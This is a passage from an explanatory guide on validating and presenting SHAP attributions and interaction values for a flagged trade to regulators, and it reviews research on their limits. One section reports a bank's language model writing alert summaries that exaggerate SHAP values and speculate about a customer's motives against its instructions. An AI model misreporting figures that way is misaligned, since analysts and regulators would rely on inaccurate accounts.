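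Explaining both the known rule and the trained classifier is useful because the two results detect different failures. If the rule is the two-feature model, explaining it directly should give an interaction value of 2.43, and any other answer points to a fault in the explanation method or its settings. The trained classifier will give a somewhat different value even if the method is perfect, because training introduces its own error. In a dataset of 10,000 trades, only about 100 have both features, so a classifier that learned the observed rate for each kind of trade would typically have an interaction value about 0.27 away from 2.43.

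The known rules should include some that SHAP interaction values can't show, such as the earlier rule that adds 6 when at least two of three warning signs are present. A validator should see this failure before interpreting zeros in a real explanation.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, ran a version of this test on classifiers small enough to calculate Shapley values exactly. The SHAP software's ranking of the features almost never matched the exact one. But the exact values assumed that every combination of inputs was equally likely, so the software should match them only if its comparison data had the same property. A fair test has to use the same comparison data for both calculations.

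### Changing the features directly

The fifth test uses the model's output directly instead of the attributions. The analyst changes one feature of the flagged case, leaves the others alone and records the new score.

| Change to the flagged trade | Score | Drop | Flagged with threshold 0? | Flagged with threshold −3.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | yes | yes |
| Size becomes ordinary | −3 | 4 | no | yes |
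| Timing becomes ordinary | −3 | 4 | no | yes |
| Both become ordinary | −4 | 5 | no | no |

Changing the trade to an ordinary size lowers the score by 4, although size has a SHAP value of only 2.385. Both numbers are right because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the effect of a single change is only one of the contributions that a Shapley value averages.

Two kinds of averaging bring the 4 down to 2.385. The first is over the comparison group, where 10% of trades are also large, so the average drop is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The second is over the order in which the features become known. Size adds 3.6 if timing is already known and 1.17 if it isn't, and the SHAP value is the average of the two.

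A regulator usually wants the 4-point drop in score from changing one feature. Someone deciding which fact to verify first, or answering a trader who says the recorded size is wrong, needs to know what would happen to this flag if that one fact changed. With the threshold at 0, correcting either feature clears the flag. The SHAP value is better for accounting for the whole gap between the trade and a typical one, because the drops from separate changes don't sum to that gap. Here they total 8, but changing both features lowers the score by only 5, since each separate drop includes the 3 points for the combination.

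The last column of the table shows why the test should include the threshold. At a threshold of −3.5, size still has a SHAP value of 2.385, and correcting it lowers the score by 4 but doesn't clear the flag. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) shows more generally that a feature with a large importance weight may have no effect on the decision. This is even clearer with the two-out-of-three rule. When all three warning signs are present, each has a SHAP value of 2, but removing any one of them doesn't change the score.

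When changing a numerical feature directly, the analyst has to choose a replacement value, preferably several, and change linked inputs together, such as a borrower's balance and credit utilization.

The same scores also test the interaction value. The second difference in the table is 1 + 3 + 3 − 4 = 3, which agrees with the interaction value of 2.43 because 81% of the comparison trades have neither feature. A mismatch that the comparison group doesn't explain suggests a rule about more than two features. For an account that meets all three conditions of the laundering rule, changing two features directly gives a second difference of 6, twice the pair's interaction value. Testing only the pairs with large interaction values would miss the two-out-of-three rule, which produces none. Testing every pair is feasible, since it takes 5,051 scores for a model with 100 features and one replacement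 value for each.

### Duplicated features and multiplied features

Researchers have also criticized using Shapley values to explain models, even when the values are calculated exactly. Kumar and colleagues argue that both main value functions cause problems, because the marginal one relies on the model's scores for unrealistic cases and the conditional one makes the result depend on which features the analyst chooses to list.

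Their argument about the conditional function works on the flagged trade. Suppose that the analyst adds a third feature, C, which is an exact copy of the timing feature B. The model and its scores stay the same. Learning C is now as good as learning B, so the two share the credit for timing:

| Features listed | Size | Timing | Copy of timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and timing | 2.385 | 2.385 | – |
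| Size, timing and a copy of timing | 2.79 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Timing's combined credit falls from 2.385 to 1.98, and size becomes the main reason for the flag. A firm could cause this change unintentionally by recording the same fact in two columns. The criticism is correct, but obvious duplication is easy to fix by treating B and C as one feature, which restores the original values. Using the marginal function also leaves those values unchanged if the model ignores C.

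A second example is a model whose score is x₁x₂. If the features are independent with averages of 0, each feature always gets half of the score. With x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the score is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, although one is a hundred times larger than the other. Kumar and colleagues count this as a failure. It seems less serious than the first, because returning either feature to its average would reduce the score to 0, so neither deserves more credit. The interaction matrix also describes the model well, with main effects of 0 and an interaction value of 1.

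### An irrelevant feature that comes first

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that exact Shapley values can rank a feature with no bearing on the outcome above the features that decide it. One of their functions can be read as a classifier that flags an account if it is active and exactly one of three required documents is missing. The output is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, and in the comparison group each of the four features is present half the time, independently of the others.

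An active account with all three documents gets no flag. The documents alone guarantee this, since the account would also escape a flag if it were inactive. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the outcome, and activity fits that definition. Yet it has the largest SHAP value:

| Feature | SHAP value | Effect of changing only this feature |
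|---|---|---|
| Each of the three documents | −0.12 | The classifier flags the account |
| Activity | +0.17 | None |

The 0.17 is calculated correctly. Inactive accounts never get a flag, so learning that an account is active doubles the classifier's expected output, from 0.1875 to 0.375. The ranking misleads only readers who take it as a list of what decided the outcome, but many would. Treating the documents as one feature helps, giving them −0.28 and activity +0.09, but activity still doesn't get zero, while the direct test gives the right answer immediately.

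Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four upwards. With four yes/no features, they prove that an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at least one of the 65,536 possible functions. They call their minimums loose, and the true number may be far higher. These results don't show how often trained classifiers behave this way, so a regulator can't assume that the problem is either rare or common.

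### Repairing the value function

One reply keeps Shapley's formula and changes what goes into it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, replace the expected score with a yes/no value:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the known features in } S \text{ guarantee the same outcome}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the account, only groups containing all three documents have a value of 1, so each document gets ⅓ and activity gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that under this value function a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. *The Explanation Game* (2025) likewise attributes the faults solely to the usual value function, not to Shapley's formula.

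The repair also works for numerical outputs if the analyst sets a tolerance for counting two outputs as the same. In an example with two yes/no features, the output is 1 whenever the first feature is present. When it is absent, the output is 1.5 with the second feature and −0.5 without it. For a case with both features, the first one settles the output, but its ordinary SHAP value is 0 and the second feature's is 0.25. The repaired values are 1 and 0. (This requires a tolerance below 0.5. Létoffé and colleagues set it at exactly 0.5, which by their own definition would make 1.5 and 1 count as the same output.)

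However, the repaired values lose a lot of information. They are never negative, and they don't distinguish a case just over the threshold from one far above it. With the threshold at 0, the flagged trade gets ½ for size and ½ for timing under both the two-feature model and the additive model. The values also depend on a guarantee over every possible combination of the unknown features, so one unrealistic combination can change a group's value from 1 to 0. They are also harder to calculate. Létoffé and colleagues prove that calculating them is NP-hard for some kinds of classifier whose ordinary SHAP values are fast to calculate, meaning that no fast general method is likely to exist.

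They therefore suggest a compromise that needs less computation, which is to give the existing SHAP software a model that outputs 1 for the same outcome as the case and 0 for any other. On six small decision trees with 112 possible cases in all, ordinary SHAP produced 43 mismatches, in which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one, and the compromise produced none. The six trees came from earlier work on this problem, so the result is little evidence about typical models. The compromise also doesn't help with the account, whose output is already 0 or 1, because it would only reverse the signs and activity would still rank first.

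For most flags, the direct test is more practical than a repaired value function. It needs no guarantee over all possible inputs, and it keeps the size of the change.

### No better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a feature's attribution alone is enough to tell how the model would respond to a change in that feature. Their theorem covers any method, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the base value and which treats the terms of an additive model separately. If the model could be any member of a sufficiently flexible class, no rule for predicting the response from the attribution is guaranteed to beat a random guess.

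When a model has only one feature, that feature's SHAP value is the case's score minus the average score, and neither number is enough to tell whether the score would rise or fall if the feature increased slightly. Suppose the score is x² − x and the case has x = 1, so it scores 0. If x averages 0 over the comparison group and x² averages 0.8, the average score is 0.8 and the SHAP value is −0.8. Increasing x to 1.1 raises the score to 0.11, although a reader would probably conclude from the negative SHAP value that increasing x lowers the score.

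The general proof exploits the same gap. For any behavior near the case and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both, by adjusting its scores far from the case. They also show that very flexible models are not the only ones affected. For scores of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, the attribution's sign is wrong for 25% to 50% of the models. (These limits hold when x averages 0 over the comparison group, as in the example, but not for every group that their statement allows.)

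A worst-case theorem may not describe the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP predicted whether the output would rise, and whether it was sensitive to the feature at all, about as well as random guessing. On simple tabular data, methods that use only the model's behavior near the case sometimes did better. Because the experiments used neural networks, they don't give an error rate for boosted trees, whose scores often stay the same after a small change and then jump.

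The usual defense of SHAP is that it explains why the score is 1 instead of the average of −3.77, not what would happen if the trade were slightly larger. This justifies the mathematics, but it is a weaker defense of how people use the results. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical trials study that interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that an eligibility rule had no effect. Kumar and colleagues add that the average may be an odd baseline, because there may be no real case with that score. In the two-feature model, every trade scores −4, −3 or 1, so none has the average score.

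Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. SHAP values can help choose which features to test, but a statement to a regulator about what would change the flag should come from the test.

### What one explanation reveals about a complex model

The attribution may still convey something else about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) sets a very weak test for this. Suppose a regulator knows what type of model a firm uses and what score the model gave one case. Many models fit those facts, and they could give different patterns of scores to a sample of other cases. An explanation is informative if it rules out at least one of those patterns.

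SHAP values fail this test for decision trees of unlimited depth with continuous features, even if the model is additive. For an additive model, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, but only at the feature's value in the case being explained. If the model's output can jump anywhere, we can't infer what the model adds for a trade of $1.01 million from what it adds for a trade of exactly $1 million. Once the depth is limited, a tree can no longer fit every pattern, and the SHAP values become informative.

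A limit on depth offers less reassurance for boosted trees, because a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 is equivalent to a single tree with a depth of up to 10,000. The theorem covers such a model, but the proof relies on a sample larger than the number of end points the tree could have, which here is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. For practical purposes, a regulator should treat the model as having no depth limit.

The result applies to a reader who has one explanation and knows nothing else about the model, and it can change if the reader knows more. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that SHAP values become informative if they vary little enough among similar cases. To check this for their explanation cards, which the next section discusses, they calculate the values for the 50 cases nearest to the one being explained.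 In one model of heart disease, a 43-year-old patient's age had a SHAP value of −0.22, and most patients of about that age had values between −0.3 and −0.1. In another example, patients of nearly the same age had values with opposite signs, so a single value would have been a poor guide to the model.

Stable SHAP values can still mislead. In a third example, the SHAP values for age rose steadily with age across the neighboring patients, yet raising the patient's age with everything else fixed lowered the predicted risk. This can happen because changing one feature can also change the SHAP values of all the others, which a plot for age alone doesn't show. Günther and colleagues prove that if each feature's SHAP values depend almost entirely on that feature within a neighborhood, the model is close to additive there. If the unexplained variance in each of d features' SHAP values is at most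 ε, the mean squared error of the additive approximation is at most d²ε, which grows quickly with d. For 20 features and ε = 0.01, the bound is 4, or a typical error of 2 in log-odds, which is too large to be useful. Changing the feature directly is again the more reliable check.

A provider can produce misleading attributions, so a regulator needs access to the model as well as the explanation. For the direct test, the regulator only needs to be able to submit cases and receive scores. The retraining test also requires the training data or the firm's cooperation.

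### Models that are readable by design

Another response to these problems is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. Günther and colleagues' 2025 paper notes that Cynthia Rudin called in 2019 for people to stop using explanations calculated after the fact, because they can be misleading and often wrong. The main alternative for tabular data is an additive model with some pairwise terms:

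$$\text{score} = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each f_i is a curve that a reviewer can plot, and each f_ij is a surface or a small table. The two-feature model has this form, so anyone can read the 3AB term directly and see that an ordinary size would lower the trade's score by 1 point for A and 3 for the combination, without needing a value function or a comparison group.

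*Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich, 2025) offers recent evidence that a readable model can be accurate. Its model uses a small neural network to turn each feature and each pair of features into a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the results. On a widely used French dataset of motor insurance claims, it predicted claim frequency more accurately than traditional insurance models and several newer neural networks. This is encouraging, but results from one dataset about a fairly ordinary event don't show that a readable model would match boosted trees at finding rare misconduct.

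Readable models also have limits. With 100 features, Richman and colleagues' design has 5,050 terms, too many to read, so developers have to restrict the number of pairs. Pairwise terms can't reproduce the laundering rule exactly. Correlated features also remain ambiguous. If registration abroad and residence abroad always matched in past cases, the formula will show which one the model relies on but not whether that choice was sensible.

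An agency can measure how many confirmed cases it would lose by using a readable model instead of a complex one. It should train both on the same data, set their thresholds so that each flags the same number of new cases, investigate all the flags, and count the confirmed cases from each model. If the readable model flags nearly as many confirmed cases, the agency has little reason to take on the extra work of testing the complex model's attributions. If it flags clearly fewer, the agency can still use it to check the complex model. A case that only the complex model scores highly may involve a rule about three or more features, so an analyst should change features directly in those cases first.

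## Presenting the explanation to a regulator

An attribution can pass every test and still not help the person who has to act on the flag. Several experiments have measured whether people judge flags better when they see SHAP values, and the results so far are disappointing.

### Do SHAP values help people judge flags?

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 159 people, mostly students, to decide whether a classifier was right about cases it had marked as positive. One of the researchers worked at Rabobank, a Dutch bank, but the experiments used public data instead of the bank's alerts.

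In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether people described in census data earned over $50,000. For each of ten people, they answered once after seeing five features and the model's confidence score, and again after seeing the SHAP values. They were right 59% of the time on the first answer and 61% on the second. The difference was not statistically significant, and a further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points.

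Five features are easy to take in without help, so the second experiment used thirteen. Another 57 people judged whether students at two Portuguese schools would pass mathematics, with SHAP values for some cases but not others. Again, the values made no significant difference to accuracy or self-reported effort.

The SHAP values did change what participants paid attention to. For one student, 11 of the 29 participants who saw the values mentioned the number of absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see them. This suggests that SHAP values can direct a reader to a feature without improving the reader's judgment.

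When the undergraduates wrote about their decisions afterwards, they cited the features most often, followed by the model's confidence score. If the SHAP values looked counterintuitive, they typically adjusted the score mentally. Weerts and colleagues worried about the reliance on the score because such scores are often poorly calibrated, meaning that events predicted with 80% probability don't happen 80% of the time. Anyone who gives a regulator a probability should therefore also report how often similar predictions have been right.

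Professional investigators might make better use of SHAP values than students do. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three fraud analysts real transactions from an online retailer, all with scores in the uncertain range that the retailer sends to people for review. The analysts were right 62% of the time with only the transaction data, 51% when they also had the model's score, and 60% when they had the data, the score and the six largest SHAP values.

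The gain of 9 points over the score alone was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a large benefit. With 200 transactions in one condition and 300 in the other, the difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The researchers had also set the share of fraud at 50%, far above what the analysts were used to.

The same three analysts took part in a larger and more realistic study, reported in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022). It used 500 transactions per condition, kept fraud at its actual rate of 15%, and let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. It also replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. This was sensible, because approving every transaction would have been right 85% of the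 time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. The new measure counts an approved fraud as a loss of three times the transaction's value, and a blocked legitimate sale as a loss of 0.8 times its value.

Two of the conditions were placebos. In one, the analysts saw an "explanation" made of randomly chosen features. In the other, the explanation was made of irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

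| Information shown | Revenue lost | Fraud caught | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 49% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 49% | 51 s |
| Data, score and SHAP values | 9.7% | 38% | 67 s |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 39% | 56 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 30% | 62 s |

The score made the analysts faster. Adding SHAP values slowed them down again without improving their decisions, and the placebos did about as well. The study's time measure added ten minutes for every case passed to a senior colleague, which accounts for about 6 of the 16 extra seconds with SHAP. The analysts also saw SHAP values before the other explanations, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts later learned to ignore explanations.

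The column for fraud caught should concern a regulator most. The analysts caught less fraud with every kind of explanation than with the score alone. The drop from 49% to 38% could be due to chance, since each condition had only about 75 fraudulent transactions, but it gives no reason to expect SHAP values to help people find misconduct.

The analysts still thought they were better informed with SHAP values, rating the available information as high quality for 64% of transactions, compared with 54% with the score alone. An agency that evaluates its explanations by asking staff whether they like them could therefore get a favorable answer about a tool that doesn't help.

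These results apply to quick decisions, which took the analysts about a minute each. An investigator who will spend weeks on a case may benefit more from knowing which facts to check first. The experiments also didn't measure whether an explanation helps someone challenge a flag or take responsibility for it, which is a large part of why regulators ask for explanations.

### Supervisors, lawyers and joint effects

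There is less evidence about the people who oversee such systems. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) draws on 13 interviews at three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. The interviewers asked the supervisors what uses of AI they would allow and what explanations they would expect. Such interviews can show what supervisors want from an explanation, but not whether they would interpret one correctly.

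In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed several kinds of explanation, including SHAP, to experts in European data protection law. The experts, acting as a bank's legal consultant in a loan application case, found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They judged the explanations largely by whether they would help a customer exercise legal rights. Only nine experts completed the questionnaire and six gave interviews, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of problems that arise than of how common they are.

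No published study seems to have tested SHAP interaction values on regulators. The closest evidence comes from *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025), which presents a tool that shows how a prediction changes as a user takes more features into account. One optional view separates the main effect of a newly added feature from its interaction with the earlier ones. Five people with extensive machine-learning experience tried the tool. They rated it highly overall, but all five struggled with that view, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

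FINCH calculates interactions differently from SHAP, and five people is a small sample. Still, if specialists struggle to separate main effects from interactions on a screen, it would be unwise to send a regulator the matrix for the flagged trade without explaining it in words.

The same study also suggests a better way to present an interaction. When working on their own, all five participants kept changing the features to see the effect on the prediction. A regulator could do the same on paper by comparing the scores for the four kinds of trade. They can see from these scores that a large size adds 4 just before an announcement and 1 on an ordinary day, without learning what an interaction value is, so the interaction value can come after the scores.

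### Saying what a number can be used for

Readers also draw conclusions that the numbers don't support, such as taking an attribution of +2.385 for size to mean that a smaller trade would have scored 2.385 less. The explanation cards proposed by Günther and colleagues make the provider of an explanation responsible for preventing such errors, by running extra calculations and stating which conclusions the reader can and cannot draw.

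Their example SHAP card is for a doctor whose patient a model has classified as having heart disease. The top of the card gives the patient's score, with a note that a higher score means a more certain classification. It also gives a description of the 50 most similar patients, for instance that they are all men aged between 29 and 62. Each feature then has a plot of those patients' SHAP values, with the doctor's own patient marked in red and a line showing the general trend.

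Two dotted lines on each plot show whether the trend is a reliable guide to the model's behavior. To draw them for age, the software changes the age of each similar patient, keeps everything else fixed, and records how much the score moves. The dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes. The doctor can use the trend to estimate how the score would change with age if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart, because the effect of age then depends heavily on the patient's other features.

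For trade size, the dotted lines would coincide in the additive model, where a large size always adds 2.65. They would be 3 apart in the two-feature model, where a large size adds either 1 or 4.

But the lines wouldn't show which other feature is responsible, whereas each interaction value belongs to a specific pair of features. The lines also depend on which cases count as similar. If every similar trade came just before an announcement, a large size would add 4 to all of them, and the lines would coincide even in the two-feature model. A regulator should therefore ask how the provider chose both the similar cases and the comparison group.

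A second kind of card, for counterfactual explanations, is easier to read. In the example, a bank has refused a loan to an applicant without savings and suggests saving 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice also holds for larger savings, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and a change of job could alter the outcome. For the flagged trade, a similar card could state that the model would not have flagged a trade of ordinary size on any day, as long as the threshold stayed at 0.

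Günther and colleagues argue that the cards could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must give the organizations that use it enough information to interpret and appropriately use its output. Those organizations could then draw on the cards when someone affected by a decision asks for an explanation under Article 86. This is the researchers' reading of the law, and it would not apply to fraud detectors, which the Act excludes from its high-risk list. They leave user studies to future work, so it is unclear whether the cards prevent the misreadings they are designed to prevent.

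The checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is for people who publish or review an explanation, whereas the cards are for people who use one. Six of its ten items cover much the same settings as the record proposed earlier for the flagged trade, from the comparison group to the random seeds. One of the six also covers how the numbers were prepared for display, such as whether the chart drops their signs.

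The other four checklist items are about how far to trust the result. The analyst should state which mathematical properties the method has and which known problems might apply, such as correlated features. They should also run a sanity check, such as shuffling the labels, retraining the model and explaining it again. With shuffled labels there is nothing real to learn, so large attributions for size and timing would be a warning sign. Finally, the analyst should report one measure of how well the attributions match the model's behavior and another of how stable they are.

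The checklist's worked example, a credit model explained with TreeSHAP, shows how easy it is to fill in such a form badly. It lists sampling error as "none", although the comparison group is a sample of 1,000 training cases. It also omits a measure of stability, which the checklist requires.

The checklist lacks two items that are important for explaining flags, one for the threshold and one for interaction values. A firm could complete all ten existing items using SHAP values alone. A regulator that adopts the checklist should add both items, and let a firm leave out the interaction values only if it says so and gives a reason. The checklist is a proposal by two researchers, so an agency can change it.

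### Summaries written by language models

Some firms now use a language model to turn SHAP values into prose. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses to find money mules, whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. A boosted-tree classifier uses 280 features to score each customer, and TreeSHAP calculates how much each feature contributed to the score. A language model running on the bank's own hardware then writes a summary for the analysts who review the alerts.

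The bank first showed its analysts charts of the SHAP values, but the analysts found them slow to interpret. Now, the language model receives the ten features with the largest SHAP values, positive or negative. Each feature comes with a description, the customer's value, the median and 90th percentile for comparison, and the SHAP value. The model also receives the customer's overall score and its rank among all cases. Its instructions are to cite only those ten features, avoid speculation, and name the features behind each red flag.

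To choose a language model, evaluators compared three on 20 alerts without knowing which model had written which summary. The winner, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.9 for completeness. The most common errors across the three models were exaggerating SHAP values, sometimes by a factor of ten, and misunderstanding the ratio between money coming in and going out. Newer language models probably make fewer such errors, but the test has a more lasting weakness. All 20 customers were confirmed mules, so it couldn't show whether the summaries make innocent customers look guilty, which is the error a regulator should worry about most.

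Analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts, compared with 61% under the bank's old rules. This doesn't show that the summaries help, because the bank replaced the rules with a classifier at the same time. The analysts also read the summary before deciding whether to confirm an alert, so a persuasive summary could raise the percentage even if the alerts were no better. Their decisions then become labels for training the next version of the classifier, which could make the problem worse. The analysts said the summaries made their work easier, which is a benefit, but the fraud analysts in the earlier study also rated their information more highly when they saw explanations that didn't improve their decisions. A fair test would give analysts the same alerts with and without summaries and have someone else determine which alerts were correct.

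One of the published example summaries mentions a recent surge in transactions and five open accounts, and adds that the customer "has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)". It suggests that this could be "an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes", although it also notes that the customer opened an account recently. The 32 years may be the customer's age, since the number of days since birth is the classifier's most important feature. The suggestion about the customer's intentions is speculation, which the instructions forbid. The analyst nevertheless confirmed the alert, and may well have been right to do so for other reasons.

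The ten values leave out too much information for even a perfectly accurate writer to explain a flag reliably. Both published examples describe suspicious facts as "combined with" one another, but the system doesn't calculate interaction values. For the flagged trade, the language model would receive the same numbers from the two-feature model and the additive model. It could therefore write that the combination was suspicious in both cases, which would be wrong for the additive model.

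The cutoff also removes 270 features, and the summary doesn't show how much of the score they account for. Across 400 of the bank's customers, the 15 most important features made up only about 46% of the total absolute attribution. The ten largest values for a particular customer may cover more than that, but the reader can't tell from the summary.

Correlated features make the cutoff even less reliable. The bank calculates many of its features over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, so several may describe nearly the same behavior. Suppose eight such features each have a SHAP value of 0.2 and ten unrelated features each have 0.3. Together, the eight contribute 1.6, more than any five of the others, but the language model receives none of them. Grouping similar features before choosing the top ten would avoid this.

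To fix the rest, the bank could also give the language model the base value, the threshold, the largest interaction values and the total of everything left out, so that the model has numbers that add up to the score. The model can't receive every interaction value, because 280 features form 39,060 pairs, but the bank should let it describe a combined effect only for pairs on its list. Software should check each number in the summary against the input before the bank sends it to anyone.

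For a formal record, a fixed template may be safer than a language model. Günther and colleagues point out that a provider can produce explanation cards automatically by inserting calculated values into a fixed text. The result is duller to read, but this method can't inflate a SHAP value tenfold or add speculation about a customer's motives.

### A note for the flagged trade

A regulator could receive the following note about the flagged trade, with the full record of settings attached:

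> The model flagged this trade because its score of 1, which corresponds to a 73% predicted probability of an enforcement record, is above the threshold of 0. Nobody has compared such predictions with the outcomes of past flags. The trade scored 4.77 higher than the average of −3.77 for all trades screened last quarter. Its large size and its timing just before a company announcement added 1.17 each, and the combination of the two added 2.43. At an ordinary size, or on an ordinary day, the trade would have scored −3 and the model would not have flagged it. The average and these contributions add up to the recorded score, and a repeat calculation gave the same result. A test that varied size and timing confirmed that the model adds extra for the combination. Compared with peers who mostly make large trades, this trade stands out mainly for its timing. Nobody has tested whether retraining the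 model would change these reasons. The figures explain the score, but they are not evidence that the trader had inside information, and they do not show why the trader bought so much that day. The first step should be to check the recorded size and time.

The note begins with the score because readers are likely to rely on it heavily, and immediately adds that nobody has checked the prediction. It leaves out the two SHAP values of 2.385, although they are correct, because a reader who saw them next to the main effects would have two different numbers for size and no obvious way to choose between them. If the direct changes had revealed a rule with three or more features, the note would need to describe that rule in words.

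Even a careful note can be misquoted by the next person who summarizes it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several unsupported claims that its authors say have appeared in published research, including that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. Four similar mistakes would be easy to make with this note:

| Tempting sentence | What the numbers support |
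|---|---|
| "An ordinary-sized trade would have scored 1.17 less." | An ordinary-sized trade would have scored 4 less, because it would also have lost the extra score for the combination. |
| "The trade was unusually large for this trader." | The trade was large compared with all trades screened last quarter. A comparison with the trader's own past trades would need a new calculation. |
| "There is a 73% chance that the trader broke the law." | The model predicts a 73% chance of an enforcement record, which also depends on which trades the agency investigates. |
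| "The interaction shows that the trader bought heavily because of the coming announcement." | The model adds extra to the score when a trade is both large and just before an announcement. The trader's reasons are a matter for the investigation. |
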